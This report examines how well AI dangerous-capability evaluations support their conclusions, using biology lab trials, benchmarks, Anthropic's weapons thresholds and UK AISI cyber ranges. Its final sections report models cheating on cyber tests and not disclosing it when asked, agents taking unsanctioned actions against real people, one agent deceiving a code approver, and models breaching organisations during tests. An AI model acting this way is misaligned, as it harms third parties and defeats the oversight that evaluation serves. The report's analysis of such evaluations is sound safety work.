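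The decision inference also has a gap, because novices aren't the only possible attackers. OpenAI itself reported that o1-preview was significantly more useful than Google to trained experts planning an attack. Even proof that the model couldn't help novices wouldn't have shown how much it could help experts.

Small doubts about each premise add up. If evaluators are 90% confident in each of the four premises, and the premises are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The chance is 60% if at most one premise can be false, and 90% if the premises are either all true or all false. If a premise is false, the conclusion could still be true, but the test would no longer be a reason to believe it.

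In the Fragile Families Challenge, a sociology project, researchers used data about children and their families to predict how the children's lives would turn out. Every model did badly, and some researchers asked whether life outcomes are unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that poor predictions support this conclusion only if researchers can rule out other causes, such as too little data or missing information. Evaluators must also rule out other causes before they infer from a low score that a model lacks a capability.

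### Why a high score doesn't prove the opposite

Conversely, scoring above experts on a quiz doesn't show that a model can help a novice build a weapon. Critics quoted in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* say biology tests show only how well models repeat facts anyone could have found on Google. SecureBio designed its Virology Capabilities Test to avoid this by asking questions whose answers aren't online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

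That strengthens the case for generalisation, but extrapolation remains difficult. A novice may understand perfect instructions and still lack the manual skill or the laboratory to carry them out. Ho and Berg examined the biological evaluations of eight AI developers in June 2025 and found that the evaluations barely tested either obstacle. They also think sceptics may exaggerate these obstacles, since experts don't rank manual skill far above other bottlenecks and many people already have access to laboratories. They see a low score as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score as highly ambiguous.

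A high score can still leave a developer unable to rule a capability out. Anthropic was in this position in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution. Ho and Berg consider the decision largely justified, although they don't think the tests provided strong evidence that the model could enable an amateur. OpenAI was later in the same position with Astra.

Direct evidence that a model helps novices would not by itself justify the decision inference. Righetti tries to quantify that inference with a model that has six parameters: the number of people with the relevant training, the share who could make a virus, the share whom others would stop, the share who would try, the chance of an epidemic, and the number of deaths. He imagines a trial in which AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus, and assumes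 that AI can also help plan a satisfactory attack. He estimates that, without new safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%.

The 90% interval around the higher figure runs from 0.15% to 13%, a factor of more than 80. Measuring a quiz score a few points more precisely would barely reduce this uncertainty, because most of it comes from not knowing how many people would try and what would happen if they did. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of prediction) reviewed the study and gave a median of 0.6%. This gives his estimate some support, but they had read his report, which may have drawn their answers towards his.

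### Do companies' results support their conclusions?

In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (June 2025) made much the same criticism of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main complaint was that the companies reported strong scores and then concluded that their models were safe enough, without explaining how they got from the scores to that conclusion.

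OpenAI's o3 matched or beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI said the fourth was close to saturation. It concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices but hadn't got there. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't consistently or completely get people through key bottlenecks, but the only scores it published were from six multiple-choice tests. Anthropic noted repeatedly that Claude Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, which it had been unable to clear as safe. That doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe, because a model weaker than a dangerous one can still be dangerous.

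Stein-Perlman also found signs of poor elicitation. Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude 3.6 Sonnet on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, whereas METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts. He admits that he picked the worst examples, so they don't show how common the problem was. He also accepts that Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest that its models weren't dangerous.

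Some thresholds were hard to make sense of. In one Anthropic trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that score. Ho and Berg point out that this would be 125%, which is impossible unless scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic didn't say whether they could.

None of the three companies seems to have answered Stein-Perlman directly, but their reports contain partial replies. Anthropic argued that certain cyber challenges were good rule-out tests because real systems are harder to attack, so a model that can't solve the challenges consistently is unlikely to be much use in an attack. The argument has the right structure, but it works only while models fail the challenges. Anthropic also admitted it wasn't sure how the benefit people got in its trials would translate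 to the real world. It said its best estimates came from a probabilistic model and that it was funding longer studies of laboratory skills. OpenAI had described its multiple-choice tests as an early indicator while it developed laboratory evaluations with Los Alamos National Laboratory.

Another defence of Anthropic, from a forum commenter, is that today's tests don't require a model to remember things over long periods or learn continuously, so a model might need an extremely high score before its success meant much in practice. This could justify a high threshold, but Anthropic would then have to explain that this was its reasoning, and Stein-Perlman mostly objected to the lack of explanation. He thinks companies could easily explain how they interpret their results, whereas better elicitation would take more effort.

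### Realism and repeatability

Evaluators can extrapolate less by testing models on tasks closer to the real activity. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for studies with clear controls and realistic conditions instead of tests that lack a theoretical basis. However, realistic tests are usually expensive and hard to repeat.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more realistic types of test, the open-world evaluation, in which an AI agent works on one or a few long tasks, usually in a live setting with real users or services. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and researchers study its logs closely instead of relying on an average score.

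In one test, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent wrote and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times, four times because of Apple's rules or technical faults and once because the agent had lost track of where its login details were. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's form, which was visible in the logs but would not have shown up in a pass-or-fail score.

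This one successful run is good evidence that an agent could get an app through Apple's real process, but weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. One success in one attempt is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 5%. The run cost about $1,000, nearly all of it for checking on Apple's review, so a hundred runs would cost about $100,000 and add a hundred test apps to Apple's queue.

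Another team also couldn't repeat the test exactly, because Apple's reviewers and rules change. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it, and if Apple tightens its checks in response, an equally capable agent might fail. They published the full logs, so others can check their analysis of this run, but that is closer to re-grading a transcript than to reproducing the result.

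Trials with people have similar drawbacks. To test Righetti's threshold, evaluators would have to detect a rise from about 1% to 11% in the share of graduates who succeed. By the standard formula, they would need roughly 85 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, all needing training, supervision and laboratory space. Participants are no longer novices afterwards, so a second trial needs new people. The developer may also replace the model before the first trial ends.

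Ho and Berg warn that even a laboratory trial could exaggerate a model's usefulness if the practice task is too easy or the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. The trial could also understate the model's usefulness, because volunteers have less time and motivation than a determined attacker.

In *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, SecureBio agrees that trials with people would provide the strongest evidence, but argues that benchmarks still have a specific and important place below them. One sensible way to combine the two is to run benchmarks on every new model and trials less often. Ho and Berg suggest a trial about every six months. Each trial would show what a given benchmark score meant for people's success at that time, and evaluators could use this to interpret later scores. They would have to be careful with models trained very differently,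 because the old relationship might not hold.

### Catastrophes that nobody can observe

A more fundamental objection is that nobody can fully validate a test of whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. Researchers can check a driving test by counting the accidents of people who passed it, but they can't release a pathogen to check a biology quiz. If a real attack ever provided that evidence, the evaluation would have failed to help prevent it.

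Evaluators can't directly check the decision inference or part of extrapolation, but they can test the rest of the chain. For example, they can count how many novices grow a harmless virus with a model's help, but they can't observe how that skill carries over to a dangerous virus or how many people would try. Validation can still be useful without a final check. Psychologists developed construct validity because they had no direct way to check personality tests.

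Safety margins can cover part of the remaining uncertainty. Suppose a company thinks serious danger begins when 11% of graduates can make a virus with its model's help, and 5 out of 100 succeed in a trial with a harmless virus. The upper 95% bound on the true success rate is about 10%, so chance alone could account for almost all of the margin between 5% and 11%. That leaves little room for a real attacker's greater motivation, or for improvements in how people use the model after the trial. The company would need far fewer successes, or a much larger trial, before it could rely on the result.

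Nobody can calculate exactly how large the margin should be, because part of it covers things that haven't been measured. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that researchers have started to adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation, but that the use of established risk methods in frontier AI is still fairly limited. Engineers in those industries can learn from component failures and near misses, whereas researchers have very few cases of lone attackers to learn from.

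Stating assumptions lets other people challenge them one at a time. Righetti published his model as a web page where readers can enter their own figures and see how the result changes. Two experts who disagree about the overall risk may find that they agree about the laboratory work and differ only on how many people would attempt an attack. This doesn't guarantee agreement. Righetti notes that experts on nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions with similar models.

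Some decisions don't require a precise estimate. Righetti values the additional harm in his scenario at about $100 billion a year. Even if that is a hundred times too high, the harm is still $1 billion a year, and a safeguard that prevented most of it for $100 million would be worth the money. But to justify releasing the model without the safeguard, a company would have to show that even the high end of the range is acceptable, and that depends on the parts of the chain with the least evidence.

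## Biology: benchmark scores against laboratory trials

Most evaluations don't test whether a model's performance on quiz questions carries over to real work. In biology, a large trial has tested this directly. By early 2025, models outscored virologists on questions about failed experiments. That summer, 153 novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, half of them with help from models from the same period. The models didn't measurably raise the number who finished the main tasks.

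### What the Virology Capabilities Test asks

In the recommended format of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a model gets credit for a question only if it picks every true statement about a problem with an experiment and no false ones. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the test has 322 questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a model called Beam, counts 279 and reports results only on the 107 that don't need images. According to the same report, the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures risk-relevant knowledge of virology, which is narrower than the ability to carry out an attack.

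The experts' average of 22% comes from about three dozen virologists. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the experts, or roughly 34 out of 36. That result is now out of date, since the latest models scored between 55% and 61% by May 2026.

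The all-or-nothing marking makes the gap between the experts and the models look larger than it is. If every question has five statements, and someone judges each correctly with probability s, independently of the others, they get the whole question right with probability s⁵. A score of 22% then means judging about 74% of statements correctly, and a score of 58% means about 90%. The models are still clearly ahead, but the experts know far more than their 22% score reflects.

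The virologists who set the baseline also could not consult colleagues, and Hindustan Times reports that teams of the top virologists do about as well as the latest models. A score above the baseline therefore shows that a model answers these questions better than a typical virologist working alone for up to half an hour. A novice might not get as much help from the model, because experts wrote the questions in technical language and included the relevant details. A novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it and recognise a bad answer.

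Two newer benchmarks are meant to be closer to real work, although neither requires anyone to do an experiment. *LABBench2* (2026), the successor to the benchmark that includes ProtocolQA, replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones and added more realistic contexts, and models' accuracy fell by 26% to 46%. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in which a model interprets raw data from routine experiments.

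### Novices taking the quizzes with a model

Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could use the models' knowledge. Ten people without a science background answered questions from six biology and general benchmarks, sometimes with several models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% with only the internet and 27.7% with models.

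Their headline result, that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%, which is still a large effect.

The finding that novices with models beat expert virologists is weaker. The novices had up to 90 minutes per question, at least three times as long as the experts, and answered only 60 of the virology questions. A score of 27.7% on 60 questions has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so chance alone could explain their 5.5-point lead.

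Models working alone usually did better than novices using them. On LAB-Bench, the best model scored 60.5% and the assisted novices 42.2%. The novices failed to get some of the models' knowledge because they asked poor questions or overruled good answers, and those who deferred more tended to score higher. Deferring helps on a quiz because a novice can copy an answer without understanding it, but in a laboratory the novice still has to do the experiment.

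### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial that tested this. Active Site, a non-profit research group, randomly assigned 77 novices to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. None had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject.

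The participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August 2025. They had five tasks: measuring out small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three made up the core sequence, a stand-in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran with their safety classifiers switched off.

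The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. These precautions are especially useful because the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, helped pay for the trial and several developers advised on it.

In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group with the internet alone. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

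The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, with 68.8% succeeding with models and 55.3% without. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. That comparison is less reliable because it leaves out people who dropped out, and having a model may have affected who stayed.

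Hong and colleagues also divided the later tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of the steps, a larger share of the group with models succeeded than of the group without them. This suggests that the models helped people get started, but it is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people account for success at one step after another.

Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between participants. They estimated that access to language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the same statistical model gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

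### Why a moderate effect remains possible

The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and superforecasters expected 12% and 27%. The internet group's success rate was 6.6%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. By the standard formula, the trial would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

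The trial is better evidence against a large effect. The raw counts give a 95% interval for the difference between the groups of about 10 percentage points worse with models to 7 points better. Righetti estimated the risk of an epidemic using a scenario in which AI enabled an additional 10% of graduates to make a virus. An effect that large lies outside the interval, at least for these tasks and models. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

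The pooled estimate is also inconclusive, because its interval includes some harm, no effect and a doubling. The statistical model gives an 85.5% probability that language models help with a typical task, but that includes help too small to matter. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, though other statistical models they tried gave similar pooled estimates.

Repeating the trial at the same size wouldn't help much if people only compared the conclusions. If the models really doubled the odds of success, each trial would have a 64% chance of missing the effect, and both would miss it 41% of the time. In that case, the second null result would look like a successful reproduction. Combining the participants of both trials in one analysis would be more useful.

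### What the trial measured

The trial measured how much access to mid-2025 models helped novices complete separate, harmless tasks in an equipped laboratory within eight weeks. The novices first had four hours of training in using such models. The trial provides good evidence about this, although the low completion rates weaken it. After the trial, but before learning who was in which group, the researchers lowered the pass mark for producing the virus because participants had received too little material to reach the original one. The change applied to both groups, so it shouldn't have favoured either.

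The trial did not test setting up a laboratory, obtaining materials or combining all the steps, which a real attacker would have to do. The success rates in both groups are therefore a poor guide to whether a real attempt would succeed. These omissions distort the estimate of uplift only if models help more, or less, with the untested stages than with the tested ones. An attacker could also take longer than the trial's eight weeks and, unlike the participants, would be free to study between sessions.

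An attacker might also learn to use the models better. In METR (2026), Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, explains that the trial measured a model's ability combined with people's skill at using it. For example, 40% of participants with models never uploaded a photograph of their work. But better technique might not have helped much, since people who used the models more didn't do significantly better at growing cells.

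The models are also out of date. Hong and colleagues published six months after their last session, but by then the developers had replaced most of the models tested. The researchers were still quick compared with those in medicine. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier.

### Bad advice and unskilled hands

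*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found a cause for the result other than a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people get only through practice. Some readers had taken the result as proof that laboratory work depends on such knowledge. For the reanalysis, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND went through the transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on a part of the DNA task that people could do entirely on a computer, choosing the right pieces of DNA and a method for joining them.

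In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who had models and requested materials asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. Many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones, which explains some of the failures that had seemed to be due to a lack of manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues counted what people used in their last attempt and found that only 29 had both the right pieces and a suitable method. So 41% of those who could have succeeded did, rather than 21%.

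The 29 were probably more capable than the others, so better advice wouldn't necessarily have brought everyone up to 41%. But the reanalysis makes it hard to attribute the whole result to poor laboratory skills. It also shows the value of re-grading, because checking the published code or rerunning the statistics would not have revealed that "requested the right materials" included people who went on to use the wrong ones.

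Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They think a new trial might find more uplift. That seems likely, but they are predicting it from the models' better advice, and nobody has yet shown how many more novices would finish the work. SecureBio also wrote the virology test, so it has some interest in showing that such knowledge matters.

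The trial offers mixed evidence on tacit knowledge. Growing cells is supposed to depend heavily on it, yet 55% of the group without models succeeded. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by SecureBio scientists (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), warns against relying on inexperience as a protection, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. On the other hand, very few people in either group completed all three core tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

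### Other uplift studies and what it would take to repeat them

Developers have mostly tested whether models help people write plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises a 2025 trial in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial from the six other developers it reviewed. Anthropic later tested people with PhDs in biology for its report on Claude Mythos Preview. They averaged 0.64 with models and 0.37 with the internet alone, but graders judged none of the plans fully workable.

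These trials are easier to run than laboratory work and can cover stages that would be too dangerous to carry out. But a grader can only judge whether a plan looks workable, and groups of 8 to 10 give very imprecise results. Small groups were also a problem in earlier laboratory trials, which Hong and colleagues found were rare and either short or limited to about ten people.

The table shows what a second team would need to repeat each kind of study.

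| Study | What a second team needs | What a matching result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | The questions, the marking rule and the model; for the baseline, virologists who haven't seen the questions | Models answer these questions better than individual experts |
| Quizzes with novices, by Zhang and colleagues | The private benchmarks, new novices and a similar choice of models | Novices can get answers out of models and pass them on |
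| Laboratory trial, by Hong and colleagues | For re-analysis, the data and the public code; for a full repeat, a laboratory, about 150 new novices and the original models without classifiers | Models from mid-2025 had no large effect on these tasks |
| Transcript study, by Rodriguez and colleagues | The transcripts and notebooks, and biologists to grade them | Many participants failed before their manual skill mattered |
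| Anthropic's planning trials | A model without safeguards, the grading rubric and new participants | People with the model write plans that score higher on that rubric |

A full repeat of the laboratory trial will become impossible once the developers retire the models. A trial with current models would be more useful for decisions, but a different result wouldn't show that the first one was wrong.

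### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for existing weapons and CB-2 for new ones. Under the definition in *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.

Throughout the summer of 2026, Anthropic judged that its strongest models had reached the first threshold but not the second. In June it called this "a much less clear judgment" for Claude Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reaches the same conclusion. It explains that the model did only modestly better or worse than Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had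 several weaknesses that limit its ability to replace scarce human experts, which Anthropic had treated as ruling out CB-2.

The CB-1 judgement concerns much the same kind of people as the laboratory trial, which found no significant uplift, but the two are compatible. Anthropic was judging models about a year newer than those in the trial, and a company that can't rule out a capability has good reason to apply safeguards as if the model had it. But the judgement doesn't prove that novices with these models succeed in the laboratory. The tests that Anthropic listed in February for Claude Opus 4.6 included long virology tasks, questions with images and an uplift trial in creative biology, none of which measures how many more people could make a weapon.

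The CB-2 judgement rules out a capability, so it depends on how hard Anthropic tried to get the model past its weaknesses. In an outside review of the decision on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR stresses that the decision depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Relying on such evaluations may be the right choice, since a quiz can't easily test whether a model could replace a leading expert. But to check the result, another team would need similar experts, the model without safeguards and Anthropic's grading standards.

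The threshold also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording was about assisting moderately resourced teams backed by experts, while the new wording requires a model that could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and it may reflect what the company always meant. On its face, though, the new wording is harder to meet, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its best specialist. Anthropic says Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which is easier to reconcile with the model being below the new threshold than below the old one.

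A trial with novices can't answer questions about expert teams. Righetti expects trials with experts to be substantially harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and researchers would have to define success at something nobody has done before.

### What would connect quiz scores to laboratory success

The 2025 trial can't show whether a higher quiz score means more help in the laboratory, because participants could switch freely between models. A better design would assign separate groups to three models with very different virology scores, and a fourth group to the internet alone. If the scores predict help in the laboratory, participants' success should rise with their model's score.

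The researchers could separate the effect of virology knowledge from that of general ability by adding two otherwise similar models to the trial, one with its virology knowledge removed. If both helped novices equally, the virology score would be a poor measure of how much a model helps them. Researchers should also record which steps each participant completes, because so few finish them all.

Between trials, evaluators could give new models the questions that novices typed in 2025 and have biologists grade the replies. This test would be closer to real use than one with questions written by experts, and would cost much less than a new trial. It would work best for the first question in a conversation, because a better reply would have led the novice to ask something different next. Evaluators could use a later trial to check whether novices succeeded more often with the models that gave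 better replies.

Like Ho and Berg, Righetti wants a trial about every six months. He puts the cost of the first trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. He considers skilled staff the bigger constraint, because the trial took four people more than a year. His proposal assumes that developers can tighten safeguards after a release, which they can't do for models whose weights anyone can download.

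Even a clear trial result would leave the size of the risk uncertain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered what would follow if a repeat of the trial found that models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

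## Cyber attack: simulated networks against real ones

Tests of cyber attack can come much closer to the real activity than a biology quiz can. Evaluators can give a model a browser that millions of people use and check whether its exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) works. Criminals and spies also use AI, and some of their attacks become public, so evaluators have more outside evidence than in biology, although all of it leaves out part of what an attacker has to do.

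### Puzzles, known flaws and simulated networks

Most cyber evaluations take one of three forms.

| Test | What the model gets | What counts as success | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | A self-contained system with a weakness | Finding a hidden string of text | Choosing a target, and combining many steps across several machines |
| Known flaw | Real software and a description of a flaw that somebody has already reported | A working exploit | Discovering the flaw, and reaching a machine that still has it |
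| Simulated network | A foothold on a network whose weaknesses form a route | Completing the steps, up to control of the whole network | Getting in, and defenders who notice |

No model could solve UK AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview had a 73% success rate on them a year later. The hardest puzzles now distinguish poorly between the best models. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

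The shortage of long puzzles also makes trends hard to measure. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. Three months later, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models exceeded that trend.

Tests built on known security flaws use real software, but their scores depend heavily on how the tests are marked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two of these tests. ExploitBench contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and Astra got full marks. ExploitGym has 869 challenges based on flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs. Astra scored 42.4% on it, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

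ExploitBench gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts ends with the model running its own code, which makes full credit easier to get. ExploitGym gives no credit for partial progress, and a second AI model checks that the exploit used the intended flaw. On one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different published flaw from memory. ExploitGym would have rejected that exploit. The two benchmarks also contain different flaws, so the scoring rules probably explain only part of the gap.

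Remembering an old flaw is a real skill, and attackers often use old flaws. But these flaws work only against software that nobody has updated, so remembering one is poor evidence that a model could break into a system with current patches.

### UK AISI's simulated company network

Simulated networks, called cyber ranges, test whether a model can combine the steps of an attack. UK AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a network of about 20 machines in four sections, with an attack that takes 32 steps from reconnaissance to full control. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

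In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, UK AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 also averaged around 22 steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

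Going from 3 successes to 6 looks like a big improvement, but it could easily be chance. Fisher's exact test takes the 20 attempts and 9 successes as given. It then works out how often a random division of the attempts into two groups of ten would split the successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6:

p = 2 × (10 + 450 + 5,400 + 25,200) / 167,960 ≈ 0.37

There are 167,960 ways to choose which 9 of the 20 attempts succeed. The numbers in brackets count the ways that leave one group with 0, 1, 2 or 3 successes, and the factor of 2 adds the same outcomes for the other group. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur 37% of the time. The 95% interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65% for the older checkpoint and about 26% to 88% for the newer one.

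Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to tell whether the checkpoints are equally good. UK AISI would need about 42 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%. It says that one attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, so 42 would cost about $3,600. Even if Mythos Preview costs several times as much, that seems affordable for a result that governments and companies rely on.

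UK AISI's second reason for considering the newer checkpoint stronger is that it finished 3 of 10 attempts on "Cooling Tower", which the older one had failed to finish. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes this range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. If the older checkpoint also had ten attempts there, Fisher's test gives p = 0.21. The newer checkpoint did better on both ranges, so an improvement is likely, but the number of finished attacks doesn't establish it.

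Failures on a range are also hard to interpret. Mythos Preview got stuck on ordinary office systems in its first attempts at Cooling Tower, so those attempts didn't show how well it could attack the industrial equipment. UK AISI says more generally that when a model stalls, evaluators can't tell from the record of its steps whether it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

A model with public weights is a useful reference for repeating range results later, because nobody can withdraw it. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, gets about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5 did, and an evaluator with a copy of the range could run the same model years from now.

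### What the range leaves out

UK AISI acknowledges that its ranges have no defenders and lack the usual defensive software. The model also starts with access to the network and isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. Performance was still rising at the largest token budget. UK AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them, but says it can't be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

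Even this modest conclusion requires some extrapolation, because the designers of a range make sure that a complete attack route exists. A small company's network may have none, or several that no designer would have thought of.

Alarms could greatly reduce how often attacks succeed. Suppose each of the 32 steps has a 5% chance of alerting defenders, who then shut the attack down. The chance of getting through unnoticed is 0.95³², or about 19%, so a model that finishes 60% of its attempts on the undefended network would finish only about 12%. If the chance is 1% per step, it would finish about 43%. The range doesn't measure the chance of detection or reward the model for keeping it low.

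Some evidence suggests that models are weaker at hiding than at breaking in. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, gave Astra a set of short challenges. Astra's average success rate was 100% in both finding and exploiting flaws and simulated network attacks, but 52% in evading detection. An undefended range therefore probably tests Astra mainly on what it does best.

In April and May, UK AISI said it was planning ranges with active defences. As of 25 November, the list of posts on its website showed no results from one. Such a range would be more realistic but harder to reproduce. Human defenders differ in skill and improve with practice, so two teams could get different scores for the same model. Automated defences would behave more consistently, though a model might learn to get round one product.

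In July, UK AISI reported that its staff had spent two weeks using frontier models to look for faults in a test copy of its own research platform, a defended cloud system. They found several, including one that nobody had noticed, which let an attacker impersonate other users. This is good evidence that models can help find faults in a real system. It is weaker evidence of whether they can attack one, because the staff worked with the models and weren't trying to stop them.

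Cheating affects these tests too. UK AISI found that every model it had checked for cheating had tried it in cyber evaluations, and that models didn't reliably report it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The share of false successes could be lower, since some attempts may fail. UK AISI counts any action outside the scope of the task as cheating, and in July some agents' out-of-scope actions reached real people.

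### Attacks on real organisations

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models, allowing internet access and switching off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the person who had to approve it. That person refused to approve the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

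Other tests in 2026 did more damage. METR found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing body announced further cases on the same day as UK AISI, and that some of the attempts the two described succeeded.

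People have also attacked organisations with AI on purpose. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people picked the targets and made the main decisions. Claude sometimes reported finding things it hadn't found.

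A single break-in at a real organisation is enough to refute the objection that models can attack only artificial targets, and there have been several. These cases also show that the ranges leave out human suspicion, which stopped the attack in UK AISI's worst case. The institute says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

But incidents can't show how often an attack would succeed. Failures rarely become public, and many victims never find out whether an attacker used AI. Ten known break-ins would mean a success rate of 20% if there were 50 attempts and 0.2% if there were 5,000. In the Anthropic case, the company gave an approximate number of targets, but only for a campaign it happened to detect on its own service. The success rate in campaigns it missed could be higher or lower.

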